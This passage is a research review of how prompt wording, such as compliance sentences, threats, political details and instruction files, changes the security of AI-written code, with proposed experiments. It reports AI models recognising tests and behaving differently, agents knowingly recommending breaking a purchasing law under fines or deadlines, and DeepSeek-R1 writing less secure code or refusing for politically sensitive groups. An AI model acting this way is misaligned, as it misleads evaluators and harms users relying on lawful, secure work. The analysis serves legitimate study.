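None of these studies tests the same models on the same coding tasks, once with only a standard's name and once with only its rules. *From Regulation to Implementation* comes closest, but it tested documents and changed several things between levels. Comparing Dhuri's 84% reduction with the gains from the SOC 2 sentence in the Vanta study wouldn't settle the question either, because the tasks, models and scores all differ.

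The two results suggest that stating the rules would work better than naming the standard where the name gives the model little guidance. The names PCI DSS and HIPAA give it almost none on decimals and repeated payments. The SOC 2 sentence, however, led the model to add most of the missing controls in storage, upload and database code, where the controls have names that commonly appear alongside the standard. Stating those rules as well might add little.

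Dhuri has published his tasks, checkers and outputs, so another researcher could test this cheaply with two new versions of the preamble. One would keep only the sentence about PCI DSS and HIPAA, and the other would keep only the rules, without the role or the names. Running both on all 50 tasks and five models would produce 500 more programs for roughly another $20, though the researcher would also have to write functional tests. If the money defects remained with the names alone but disappeared with the rules alone, that would be strong evidence that the rules caused the improvement. If they also disappeared with the names alone, the models would probably be responding to the seriousness of the setting, since neither standard mentions decimals.

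## Does code also change with wording that carries no requirement?

The tone or subject of a compliance sentence may change the code even if the model ignores the standard it names. These side effects can hide a real response to the standard or make it look as if there is one when there isn't. Suppose the name SOC 2 raises the share of upload handlers with an access check by 20 points, but a threatening tone lowers it by 8. A researcher who compares a threatening SOC 2 prompt with a neutral one would measure a 12-point increase and underestimate the name's effect.

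### Threats, praise and official language

Deaconu and colleagues tested whether the tactics people use to influence coworkers also affect the code a model writes. They started with 11 tactics from organisational psychology and dropped four that didn't suit a single request to a model. A workplace questionnaire describes four behaviours for each tactic, and they wrote prompts that included all four. They wrote two versions of the pressure tactic and added a neutral prompt, which made nine conditions.

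| Framing | Text placed before the coding problem |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Only asks for a solution |
| Rational persuasion | Explains that passing the tests earns credit and saves debugging |
| Exchange | Offers credit and promises to use the answer as the reference solution |
| Inspirational appeal | Presents the task as a chance to inspire new developers |
| Ingratiation | Praises the model's skill |
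| Personal appeal | Asks a friend for a favour |
| Legitimating | Cites official policy, a formal agreement and established practice |
| Pressure | Gives an order, says "I will be watching you" and warns of bad consequences |
| Alternative pressure | The same, except that the user will review the work afterwards |

The study tested five open-weight models, four of them from the Llama family or based on it, on two sets of Python tasks. LiveCodeBench has 1,055 self-contained competition problems. The study also used 485 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing real faults in open-source projects.

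| Measure | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests | Framing has an effect (p = 0.001); lower under pressure (p = 0.002) and alternative pressure (p = 0.03) than neutral | No significant effect (p = 0.45) |
| Low-severity Bandit warnings | Framing has an effect (p < 0.001); more under pressure (p < 0.001) and alternative pressure (p = 0.0004) | No significant effect (p = 0.60) |
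| Share of comments | No overall effect (p = 0.73), but more with legitimating than neutral (p = 0.03) | No significant effect (p = 0.32) |
| Lines of code | No significant effect (p = 0.98) | No overall effect (p = 0.13), but more under pressure than neutral (p = 0.0025) |

The effects on LiveCodeBench were small. After allowing for the other factors, framing accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in correctness and 2% of the variation in warnings. The largest differences between two framings were 0.25 and 0.30 standard deviations. The paper gives no pass rate for each framing, so readers can't convert these figures into a number of extra failures. The exact p-values for correctness should also be treated with some caution, because the team analysed pass-or-fail results with a negative binomial model, which is designed for counts.

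Length alone doesn't explain the drop in correctness. The pressure prompt has 55 words and the neutral prompt has eight, but the legitimating prompt has 45 and didn't significantly lower correctness. The pressure prompt also includes a demand for work "to the highest possible standard", so asking for quality didn't prevent the decline. Because the prompt combines an order, a threat and a promise to watch, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

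The legitimating prompt, the closest of the nine to a compliance sentence, had no significant effect on scanner warnings either, so there is little sign here that official language by itself makes code safer. Two of the researchers read 350 responses without knowing the framing, and they did find error handling more often in those written for the legitimating prompt. But the sample included only about 39 responses per framing, and the team had drawn it from the highest and lowest scorers.

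The SWE-bench results are weak evidence that tone doesn't matter in real projects. Scores changed by an average of 27% between runs, compared with 1% on LiveCodeBench, which makes small effects hard to detect. The team also calculated warnings and code length only for successful patches, so any patch that failed because of pressure was left out of the security comparison. Tone may also matter less when a prompt contains existing code, formatting rules and an example patch, as the SWE-bench prompts did.

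Deaconu's team attributes the effects to patterns in the models' training text, where commands and threats may often accompany certain styles of answer. The results may not hold for the systems in the SOC 2 experiment, because all five models are now old and the team excluded commercial models such as Claude.

### Politically sensitive details

The subject of a prompt may matter as well as its tone. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so any filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results.

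CrowdStrike began the system message with "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The message could then name an organisation ("for a healthcare provider"), add a political detail ("based in Tibet"), or do both. CrowdStrike combined 121 such endings with 50 coding tasks and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 responses. Another language model rated how vulnerable each response was. A person also rated 85 of the responses, and measured against those ratings, the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

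With no added details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. The rate rose to 27.2% when the message said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which the report describes as "almost 50%". The report also says mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code.

The Tibet example differed from the baseline by mentioning both Tibet and an industrial control system. The report gives no rate for an industrial control system alone, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from the location. The size of the rise is also uncertain. Each ending had 250 responses, and if the baseline had 250 too and all the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 16 points. This was also the largest increase the report describes among 121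 endings, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

CrowdStrike suggests *emergent misalignment* as an explanation, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour causes unwanted behaviour elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the Chinese government's political line could have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, and those associations might have affected its code. The company says it lacks the information to establish the cause. A better test would compare R1 with an otherwise similar model that hadn't received the political training. An unusual subject might also disrupt the code whatever its politics. One ending, "run by the Islamic State", could help to test that idea, but the report gives no separate rate for it.

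Refusals complicate the comparison too. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, and the report doesn't explain how the vulnerability rates account for refusals. If they were left out, the remaining tasks may have been easier or harder on average than the full set.

CrowdStrike calls all of its added details irrelevant to the coding tasks, but "for a healthcare provider", "for a financial institution" and "in a highly sensitive environment" are declared deployment contexts, and a careful programmer might add safeguards for any of them. The report doesn't list the results for these endings separately, although they would bear directly on regulatory framing.

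### Deleted phrases and unclear requests

Edits to the task itself can also change the code, though many such edits remove information as well as wording. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) used a grammar parser to delete one phrase at a time from 150 programming requests, producing 4,320 variants for each of three languages. Three open models wrote a program for every original and variant, and the team scanned the programs with CodeQL.

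| Model | Flawed Python programs, original requests | Flawed Python programs, one phrase deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40.7% | 45.5% |
| Phi-4 | 38.0% | 45.2% |
| Athene-V2 | 37.3% | 39.1% |

The paper's figures show that the Python rate rose for all three models after the deletions, although its text says the rate was lower. In Java, the rate rose clearly for one model, barely changed for another and fell slightly for the third. In C, it stayed below 1.4% throughout.

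Some deletions removed real requirements. The paper's examples include verbs such as "sanitize" and "validate" and conditions that begin with "only if". Deleting those words changes the task, so a worse program doesn't show that the model was sensitive to grammar. Cicalese and colleagues also didn't discuss the kinds of deletion that made code significantly safer, which makes the effects look more one-sided than they were.

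In their most dramatic result, every program from two of the models was flawed when the deleted phrase came from the sixth sentence of a Python request. But only long requests have a sixth sentence. If those few requests describe tasks that models usually get wrong, the programs would be flawed wherever the deletion fell. Comparing each variant with its own original would separate the effect of the deletion from the difficulty of the task.

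Wang, Zhong and colleagues separated wording from content more cleanly in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025). They wrote 165 Python tasks at four levels of clarity, from an expert's full specification to a novice's request with gaps and contradictions. The prompts had similar lengths and never mentioned security. The team then reworded every prompt twice, once with synonyms and different sentence structures and once with the information reordered. The table shows the percentage of working programs that had a vulnerability, averaged over ten models.

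| Type of weakness | Clearest prompts: original / synonyms / reordered | Least clear prompts: original / synonyms / reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6 / 12.4 / 13.7 | 49.8 / 49.8 / 53.0 |
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1 / 21.1 / 20.9 | 58.6 / 54.8 / 53.0 |
| Injection and similar faults | 31.3 / 32.7 / 31.8 | 30.8 / 29.9 / 31.0 |
| Calculation | 4.8 / 4.9 / 3.5 | 4.4 / 5.5 / 3.8 |

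Unclear requests more than tripled the rate of access-control flaws but made almost no difference to injection faults. This may be because access control depends on who should be able to do what, and an unclear request leaves the model to guess. Rewording had much less effect. Across all eight types of weakness and all four levels of clarity, the three wordings never differed by more than 5.6 points.

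Even so, 5.6 points is more than the 4-point improvement Blain and Noiseux found when they asked for secure code. A researcher looking for an effect that small could mistake the result of one lucky wording for it.

The study's estimate for clarity has two weaknesses. The least clear prompts contain contradictions as well as omissions, so the sharp rise doesn't come from vagueness alone. The figures for agreement between the raters who checked the prompts are also labeled as placeholders, so the paper hasn't yet shown that different people would assign the prompts to the same clarity levels.

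### Vaguer prompts that sometimes work better

A change of wording can alter programs even when its average effect is small. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 3,651 altered prompts. They altered the prompts by replacing precise terms with vaguer ones, deleting a single requirement, or adding typing and formatting errors.

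On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the edits caused four programs to start passing for every ten that stopped. On LiveCodeBench, gains and losses were almost equal, with a ratio of 0.99. LiveCodeBench problems include descriptions, limits, examples and format rules that repeat much of the same information, so a model can often recover a missing detail from elsewhere in the prompt.

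One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. The correct method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path. With the original prompt, a model subtracted only the longest single road and answered 14 instead of 11. When Akli and colleagues deleted the line limiting each road's length to 10⁹, the model used the correct method. They think the large number, together with a warning about overflow, led the model to a familiar but wrong solution. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result, so it remains a hypothesis.

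Random variation between runs would also produce about as many gains as losses, so the ratio of 0.99 is not enough to show that the edits caused either. The 69 LiveCodeBench problems that consistently improved across several models are better evidence, but new runs would be needed to show how many of those improvements recur.

A compliance sentence could act the same way. "SOC 2" might make a model more likely to use a standard login template that doesn't fit the task, or less likely to use a faulty one. Either change would affect the program without the model applying any SOC 2 control.

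### Could a compliance sentence look like a test?

A model might take "Our auditors check this code against SOC 2" as a sign that a company will inspect its software, which is part of what the developer meant. It might also take the sentence as a sign that a researcher is grading its answer. That would be a problem for an experiment, because a model that adds controls for a grader may not add them in ordinary work.

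A short, self-contained task in an empty folder already resembles a test, and a formal sentence about an audit could make it seem more like one. None of the coding studies discussed here tests whether this happens. Deaconu and colleagues mention that models may recognise an evaluation and adjust their answers. One of their precautions was to repeat most of the runs, but repetition measures random variation and wouldn't reveal whether a model assumed every time that it was being tested.

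Correctness fell with their alternative pressure prompt, which said there would be a review. But the prompt also contained an order and a threat, so this result too leaves open whether code changes with wording that carries no requirement.

A direct test would vary the mention of SOC 2 and the apparent purpose of the request separately. Half the prompts could say "This is a benchmark task" and half "This code goes live tomorrow", with and without the SOC 2 sentence in each half. If SOC 2 adds many controls in the benchmark version and few in the live version, its effect depends on whether the request looks like a test. Stating the purpose could also change how careful the model is, so the test would measure the effect of SOC 2 within each half and compare the two effects.

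When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can also search that text for mentions of tests or graders. CrowdStrike read R1's reasoning this way and found that the model sometimes described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" before refusing. Finding no such remarks would be weaker evidence, because a model may not write down everything that influences its answer.

### What a placebo needs to share with the real sentence

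A compliance prompt may combine a standard's name with a threat, a review or a particular kind of workplace. A bland sentence about Project Heron shares none of these. The placebo therefore has to keep the extra feature and drop the standard, as in these invented pairs:

| Compliance prompt | Placebo with the same feature |
|---|---|
| "We lose the contract if this fails its SOC 2 audit." | "We lose the contract if this arrives late." |
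| "Auditors will review this code against SOC 2." | "Colleagues will read this code on Friday." |
| "This runs in a clinic and is subject to HIPAA." | "This runs in a clinic." |

The clinic sentence may prompt useful safeguards by itself, so it suits a test of what HIPAA adds, not of the whole compliance prompt.

The placebo also mustn't make the task clearer. "Each customer has a separate account" would do so, because the model can infer from it who should be able to open which documents, even though it sounds like background. Wang and Zhong's results suggest that such a clarification would matter most for access control.

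A placebo that works for one model may not work for another. In R1, the name of a region may have affected a payment handler, which few people would expect. Researchers should therefore compare the placebo with the neutral prompt separately for each model, and count refusals as results. They should also check whether the placebo changes the outcome on more individual tasks than a second batch of neutral runs does.

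Sensitivity to wording matters more when the effect under study is small. The SOC 2 sentence raised the two older Claude models' scores by 46 points on the upload handler, far more than any percentage-point change from rewording or political details reported here. Those changes come from other models and measures, but they suggest that tone is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The same sentence added only 4 points on the login service, and an unlucky choice of placebo could easily create or hide a difference that small.

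## Why might a compliance statement leave the code unchanged?

The SOC 2 sentence raised the two older Claude models' login scores by only 4 points. In Blain and Noiseux's study, a general request for security lowered the vulnerability rate by at most 4 points. Sometimes the code does change, but the experiment is too small to show it or its scorer doesn't detect it. Otherwise, there are at least eight possible causes, which can occur together and need different remedies.

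| Possible cause | How it might look in the upload handler | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The control is already present | Neutral code already keeps email addresses out of the log | Tested on code |
| The standard states an aim and no technical measure | The model recalls "least privilege" but not which check to write | Tested on legal documents only |
| The model doesn't link the standard to the task | It associates SOC 2 with company policy, not with file downloads | Conjecture |
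| The model reads the task narrowly | The request mentions storing documents, so the model adds no way to delete them | Conjecture that fits one study |
| The model can't implement the rule | It writes an ownership check that compares the wrong two values | Tested on ordinary coding tasks |
| The usual library call is the unsafe one | The shortest code that stores a file has no access logging | Conjecture with indirect support |
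| Other instructions or existing code outweigh the statement | Every other download route in the repository lacks an ownership check | Tested for existing code; tested for instructions only outside coding |
| A long session buries the statement | The developer mentioned SOC 2 ten tasks earlier | Conjecture |

### Controls the model already writes

A compliance statement can't add a control that the code already has, as in Dhuri's two tasks that emphasised time zones. Vanta's researchers suggest that a control appears unprompted when programmers normally include it in that kind of code. Hashing passwords is part of writing a login endpoint, so all their neutral login services hashed them.

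A researcher can test for a ceiling by scoring the neutral code one control at a time and setting aside the controls that nearly every run includes. If the statement improves the remaining controls, the ceiling was hiding its effect; otherwise, something else explains the lack of improvement. The login services still lacked a hook for multi-factor authentication, so a ceiling explains only part of their small gain.

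The check has to be repeated for each model, because a task may leave room for improvement for one model but not for another. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave the same 15 tasks to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. On six of the tasks, exactly one of the two agents had mixed results, sometimes passing and sometimes failing.

### From a standard's name to a control

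A model given only the words "SOC 2" has to get from the standard's name to a working control, and a failure at any step results in the same unchanged code.

*From Regulation to Implementation* provides the best evidence that aims are hard to use. It found that a list of required items made data-protection assessments more consistent but quoting GDPR did not. A similar test on code would compare three additions to the upload task: the standard's name ("This service is subject to SOC 2"), its aim ("People may reach only the data they need") and a specific measure ("Only the person who uploaded a document may download it"). If the aim works as well as the measure but the name doesn't, the model can choose the control itself but isn't inferring the aim from the name. If only the measure works, the model isn't deriving the check from the aim.

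A model may also have learned SOC 2's criteria for data access and still not connect them with a download route. None of the studies discussed here tests this directly. One way to test it is to ask the model in one session what SOC 2's criteria for data access are in general, then give it the upload task in a separate session and ask which parts of SOC 2 apply to it. If the model answers the first question well but leaves access out of the second answer, it has not made the connection.

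A model may also read the request narrowly, recognising that the standard calls for a control but treating that control as outside the request. The Vanta paper gives this as the reason its models left out multi-factor authentication hooks and account removal even when the prompt included the SOC 2 sentence. The models clearly recognised the standard's name, since they added other controls in response to it, but the researchers didn't test whether narrow reading explains the omissions.

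A developer may also want the model to read a request narrowly. Dhuri instructed the model in the preamble to implement exactly what the task asked and not to invent scope, which is sensible for someone who wants a small change. To test whether narrow reading is the cause, a researcher can keep the SOC 2 sentence and add "Include whatever SOC 2 requires, even if the request doesn't mention it." This permits additions without naming a control. If the model then adds account removal, it could already connect that control with SOC 2 and had left it out as beyond the request.

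### What instruction files change

Many companies would put a compliance statement in a repository's instruction file, where every coding session can use it. Two studies have tested whether such files help agents complete programming tasks.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding setups: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 Mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. It used 300 established tasks from popular Python projects and 138 new tasks built from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted every task once with no instruction file and once with a model-generated one. On the 138 new tasks, each agent also made an attempt with the developers' own file.

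| File added | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Average rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model | 300 established | −0.5% | 0.87 | 20% |
| Generated by a model | 138 new | −2% | 0.37 | 23% |
| Written by developers | 138 new | +2.4% | 0.21 | 19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant. The paper's headline figure of more than 20% extra cost fits the generated files better than the developers' files. The paper reports 19% as the largest increase for developers' files, but its cost figures show that 19% is the average across the four pairings. For GPT-5.2, cost rose 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.

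The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap could reflect which projects use uv, but the agents also used such tools more when the team added a file to the same repository. When a file was present, the agents ran more tests and read more code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that a failure to follow instructions doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

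The main limitation for a compliance statement is that the study measured success by functional tests. A handler would normally pass these with or without an access log, so an instruction file could have led the model to add one without changing the score. The team leaves security to future work. It also recommends that developers limit instruction files to requirements that the repository doesn't already make clear, such as unusual conventions. Under that advice, a file could include a specific compliance rule but not a long description of the codebase.

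Khatri varied how the agent received the information across three conditions. The agent had no file, had the full instruction file in its input, or could open a set of notes organised by topic. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 did 17, running each task three times per condition, for 288 scored runs.

| Agent | No file | Full file | Notes on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
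| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri estimates that any difference is below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but also calculates that the design would miss a true 30-point effect 43% of the time. Most tasks either always passed or always failed, so they contribute differences of zero and make the estimate look more precise than the few informative tasks justify. The result is therefore weak evidence that instruction files have no effect.

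One file, which warned that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, did seem to change how an agent worked. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the full file and 1.67 times with the notes. Khatri noticed this pattern afterwards, in only four tasks, so it needs confirmation. It also shows how a file could influence an agent without affecting the pass rate.

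Dhuri argues that ordinary instruction files fail because they describe how a team works, whereas his preamble states what must be true of the finished code. He cites a case study by Marri in which a file of 15 security principles cut detected weaknesses in a banking application from 11 to 3. That study had one developer, one model and no statistical control. Dhuri's own preamble reached the model in a single request, with no repository or tools. He plans to put the same text in an AGENTS.md file and test it with an agent, which would show whether the content or the setting explains the difference.

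### Failing to implement a known rule

A model may correctly identify what a rule requires and still write code that doesn't do it. Khatri examined four attempts that had failed only a few tests. In one, the agent identified a related rule from the existing code but connected the rule's check incorrectly. In another, it designed a whole optimisation correctly except for a bug. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, not knowledge that a file could have supplied.

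Another of the four cases fits that conclusion less well. The task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. The instruction "Renew the token before it expires" might have prevented this mistake. Khatri reran this task and one other with the repositories' real files. Codex failed all 18 attempts. Claude Code passed the token task in two of three attempts without a file, one of three with the full file and none of three with the notes. The real files didn't help, but Khatri leaves open whether an instruction written for the task would.

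Compliance rules can be hard to implement too. When Konala and colleagues gave 16 models a full list of server settings, only four produced valid code that the researchers accepted. It is less clear whether difficulty explains the memory flaws in Blain and Noiseux's tests. The models recognised most of their proven flaws on review, but recognising a missing guard is easier than writing a correct one everywhere it is needed.

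A researcher can test whether a model is able to implement a rule by asking for the control alone. For the upload handler, this would be a short function that takes a user and a document and decides whether to allow the download. If the function fails its tests, the model has trouble implementing the rule. If the model writes the function correctly but leaves the check out of the full handler, it is able to implement the rule but isn't doing so there.

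### Unsafe shortcuts and safer libraries

In many libraries, the shortest code that completes a task is also the least safe. The Vanta researchers give boto3, Amazon's library for controlling its cloud services from Python, as an example. Creating a storage area takes one call and uploading a file takes another. Securing the storage takes four more, and the program runs without error if they are missing. In Terraform, by contrast, such settings are named options.

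The older models' neutral Terraform configurations scored 30 points higher than their storage tools, or about 17 points higher after crediting Amazon's default protections. That gap might come from the library, but the two tasks also involved different services and lists of controls. Writing the same storage tool in both boto3 and Terraform, with one list of controls, would be a fairer test.

Blain and Noiseux found a similar shortcut in C. All seven models wrote `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for n integers, without first checking that the multiplication wouldn't overflow. The researchers hypothesize that the models learned this from public C code, most of which omits the check, but they didn't examine any training data.

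If habit is the problem, changing the library may work better than changing the prompt. C's `calloc(n, sizeof(int))` takes the element count and element size separately, and in the major modern C libraries the call fails if their product is too large. A company could similarly provide a function such as `store_document(user, file)` that encrypts the file, records its owner and logs the action. The shortest code would then include those controls whether or not the developer mentioned SOC 2. Amazon's default encryption already works this way.

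A library can't determine every requirement, such as how long a clinic must keep a letter or whether support staff may open one. A model may also call boto3 directly instead of using the company's function. Naming the function in the instruction file would probably help, because Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used a repository's own tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise. Those were mostly command-line tools, so the rates for library functions could differ. A stronger safeguard is to remove the application's direct access to storage, so that it can store files only through a separate service that applies the controls.

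None of these studies compares a safe library with a compliance statement. A simple experiment would test boto3 and the safe function, each with and without the SOC 2 sentence. If the safe function produces the controls under the neutral prompt, and the sentence adds few of them with boto3, the usual library is a likely obstacle.

### Competing goals and existing code

Other parts of the model's input may outweigh a compliance statement. Sun and colleagues found with their paired repositories that insecure code nearby can greatly reduce the share of secure implementations. To test whether existing code is preventing the statement from having an effect, a researcher can repeat the request, including its SOC 2 sentence, in a copy of the repository whose download routes already check ownership.

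Instructions can also compete with each other, though the most detailed experiment on this is about purchasing rather than code. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a printer toner supplier. The system message told the assistant to watch costs and delivery times. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days but lacked ISO 14001, an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took seven days.

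The researchers varied how the prompt described the law and whether it mentioned a fine, and ran each combination 25 times. The small fine was $2,400, with an audit described as "unlikely". Breaking the rule also saved $2,400, so the expected fine was less than the saving unless a fine was certain. The table shows how often some of the models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Law requires certification, no fine mentioned | Same requirement, small fine | Law mentioned, no fine |
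|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |

Mentioning a small fine cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, and mentioning a large fine and a likely audit restored it to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, perhaps because the parents treated it as a price. Five of the 12 models stayed at 100% when the prompt stated the requirement directly, although the paper describes substantial falls across all of them.

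The last column may matter more for code. Okamoto and colleagues describe it as a softer wording of the same rule, but the sentence they quote refers only to "an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1k" and does not mention the certificate. The models could see which suppliers had one but had to guess that it mattered. This resembles naming SOC 2 without stating any of its rules, so some of the drop may come from missing information rather than the softer tone.

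Pressure from colleagues had even larger effects. When the law was only mentioned and the fine was small, an urgent deadline left every model at 9% compliance or below. Adding an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user requested brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%, but no other model above 45%. However, the deadline was also a practical constraint, because the certified suppliers took at least seven days and might have missed it.

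The models mentioned the regulation in 94.5% of 6,743 violations, so in most cases they hadn't overlooked it. They described the rule and recommended breaking it, or noted it and didn't follow it.

The experiment gives a reason to check coding prompts for competing goals, such as "Keep the cloud bill as low as possible" or "This has to ship today." It also suggests leaving the size of a fine out of a compliance statement. But it can't show how often coding models drop a control for such reasons, because it involved no code and none of the Claude models from the SOC 2 study. To comply, the assistant also had to pay almost twice the lowest price among five suppliers, while an ownership check takes a few lines of code and costs almost nothing to run.

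A coding version could test every combination of the SOC 2 sentence and the instruction about the cloud bill. If adding the instruction makes the model drop encryption keys and stored logs, which cost money, but keep the ownership check, which is free, the model is probably weighing the rule against the expense. If the model drops both kinds of control, the instruction may be making it do less work in general.

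### Long sessions and accumulating requirements

In a long session, hours of code and test output can separate the compliance statement from the request it should affect. Khatri cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which language models often underused information in the middle of a long prompt. Agents also summarize old text to save space, and the summary may omit the statement. None of the coding studies here measures how often either problem affects a compliance requirement.

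If a handler requested late in a session has fewer controls than one requested at the start, a researcher can repeat the late request with the SOC 2 sentence placed directly before it. If the controls return, that suggests the original sentence had lost its influence. If they don't, the code that built up during the session may be a better explanation.

Having many requirements can cause trouble even in a short session. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) studied agents that had to write backend applications with a prescribed architecture, database and way of connecting the two, while the application's interface stayed the same across tasks. According to Clauday's summary of the paper, *Add real-world rules and your coding agent quietly falls apart*, the study used 80 new applications and 20 additions to existing ones, across eight web frameworks. Capable agents' pass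 rate on test checks was about 30 percentage points lower when the task was fully specified than when it had no structural requirements.

That result concerns demands on the program's structure, not legal rules or the length of a session. Failed checks also don't show that an agent ignored a requirement, since it may have broken something else while trying to meet it. The finding is still a reason not to add another rule every time a control is missed. Dhuri acknowledges that his short preamble worked with seven constraints and that a longer one might not.

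A researcher could separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of requirements by adding the SOC 2 sentence to three prompts of equal length: one with neutral filler and no other requirements, one with five requirements, and one with 15. If SOC 2 controls disappear only as the number of requirements grows, length isn't the cause.

### Writing the specification as a separate step

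A team can also have the model turn a vague statement into a specification before coding begins. In InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off*, Garg describes testing this approach on a small banking service with 20 rules. One rule was that repeating a transfer request must not move the money twice.

A weaker model's code passed 23.8% of the time when the model wrote it directly, and no more often when a single prompt asked for a specification followed by the code. When the model wrote the specification first and implemented it in a fresh step, the pass rate rose to 45% and half as many builds failed to assemble. A stronger model, which already did well, gained only about two points from the specification.

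The result for the weaker model comes from a sample of four and isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.18). The staged version also ran the model twice, so the extra pass could explain some of the gain. A fairer comparison would have the model write code and then rewrite it in a fresh step with no specification.

Garg ran a different kind of control on easier tasks, where the model had to write a single function. The success rate was 59% when the model wrote code alone, 92% when it wrote a specification first and 95% when it only reasoned about unusual cases first. Most of the improvement on those tasks seems to have come from thinking before coding.

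For SOC 2, a person would first ask the model to list the safeguards the upload handler needs, then correct the list. In a fresh session, the model would write the handler from the corrected list. This could help when the standard is too vague or the model doesn't connect it to the task. It wouldn't help much if the model can't write a correct ownership check.

### Diagnosing one failed handler

Suppose a developer adds "This service is subject to SOC 2" to the upload task and gets a handler that lets any logged-in user download any document because it doesn't check ownership. The code had room to improve, so a ceiling can't be the cause. The developer can try four steps, each giving the model more help than the last. Each step should be run several times from the original input, since one success may be luck.

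1. **Ask what the standard requires.** Give a new session the task and the SOC 2 sentence, and ask which safeguards the handler needs. Don't mention downloads. If the answer leaves out ownership, ask how the handler should limit people to the data they need. A good answer to that question suggests that the model knows the measure but didn't connect it with SOC 2. A poor one suggests that it can't get from the aim to a measure.

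2. **Ask the model to review its own code.** Request a check against SOC 2 and a corrected version, again without mentioning downloads. If the model adds the ownership check, it had the necessary knowledge and skill but didn't use them while writing.

3. **State the rule.** Add "Only the person who uploaded a document may download it" to the original request. If this works after the model failed to name the rule in the first step, the standard's name was giving it too little guidance.

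4. **Supply a safe library.** Provide `get_document(user, document_id)`, which refuses anyone but the owner, and tell the model to use it. If only this works, the model either can't write the check or keeps falling back on the usual unsafe call. Asking for the check as a separate function will show which.

A failed review is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the rule. Garg had three strong models review banking code with known defects, and they found about 38% of the defects whether or not they had the specification. A successful review can also mislead, because any second look might help. Some sessions should therefore get only a neutral request to double-check the code. In the purchasing experiment, such a request was often enough to make a model correct a choice that broke the rule.

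If the review works, three causes remain, and the developer can test for each by changing one thing in the original request. Adding permission to go beyond the request tests whether the model interpreted it too narrowly. Removing instructions about cost or speed tests whether they conflicted with compliance. In a long session, repeating the SOC 2 sentence just before the request tests whether the earlier mention had stopped affecting the output.

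If the safe library also fails, the developer should check for an instruction that conflicts with it and inspect the download routes already in the repository. Running the same request in a copy of the repository with those routes corrected will show whether the model was imitating them. If it was, the original routes also expose documents and need fixing.
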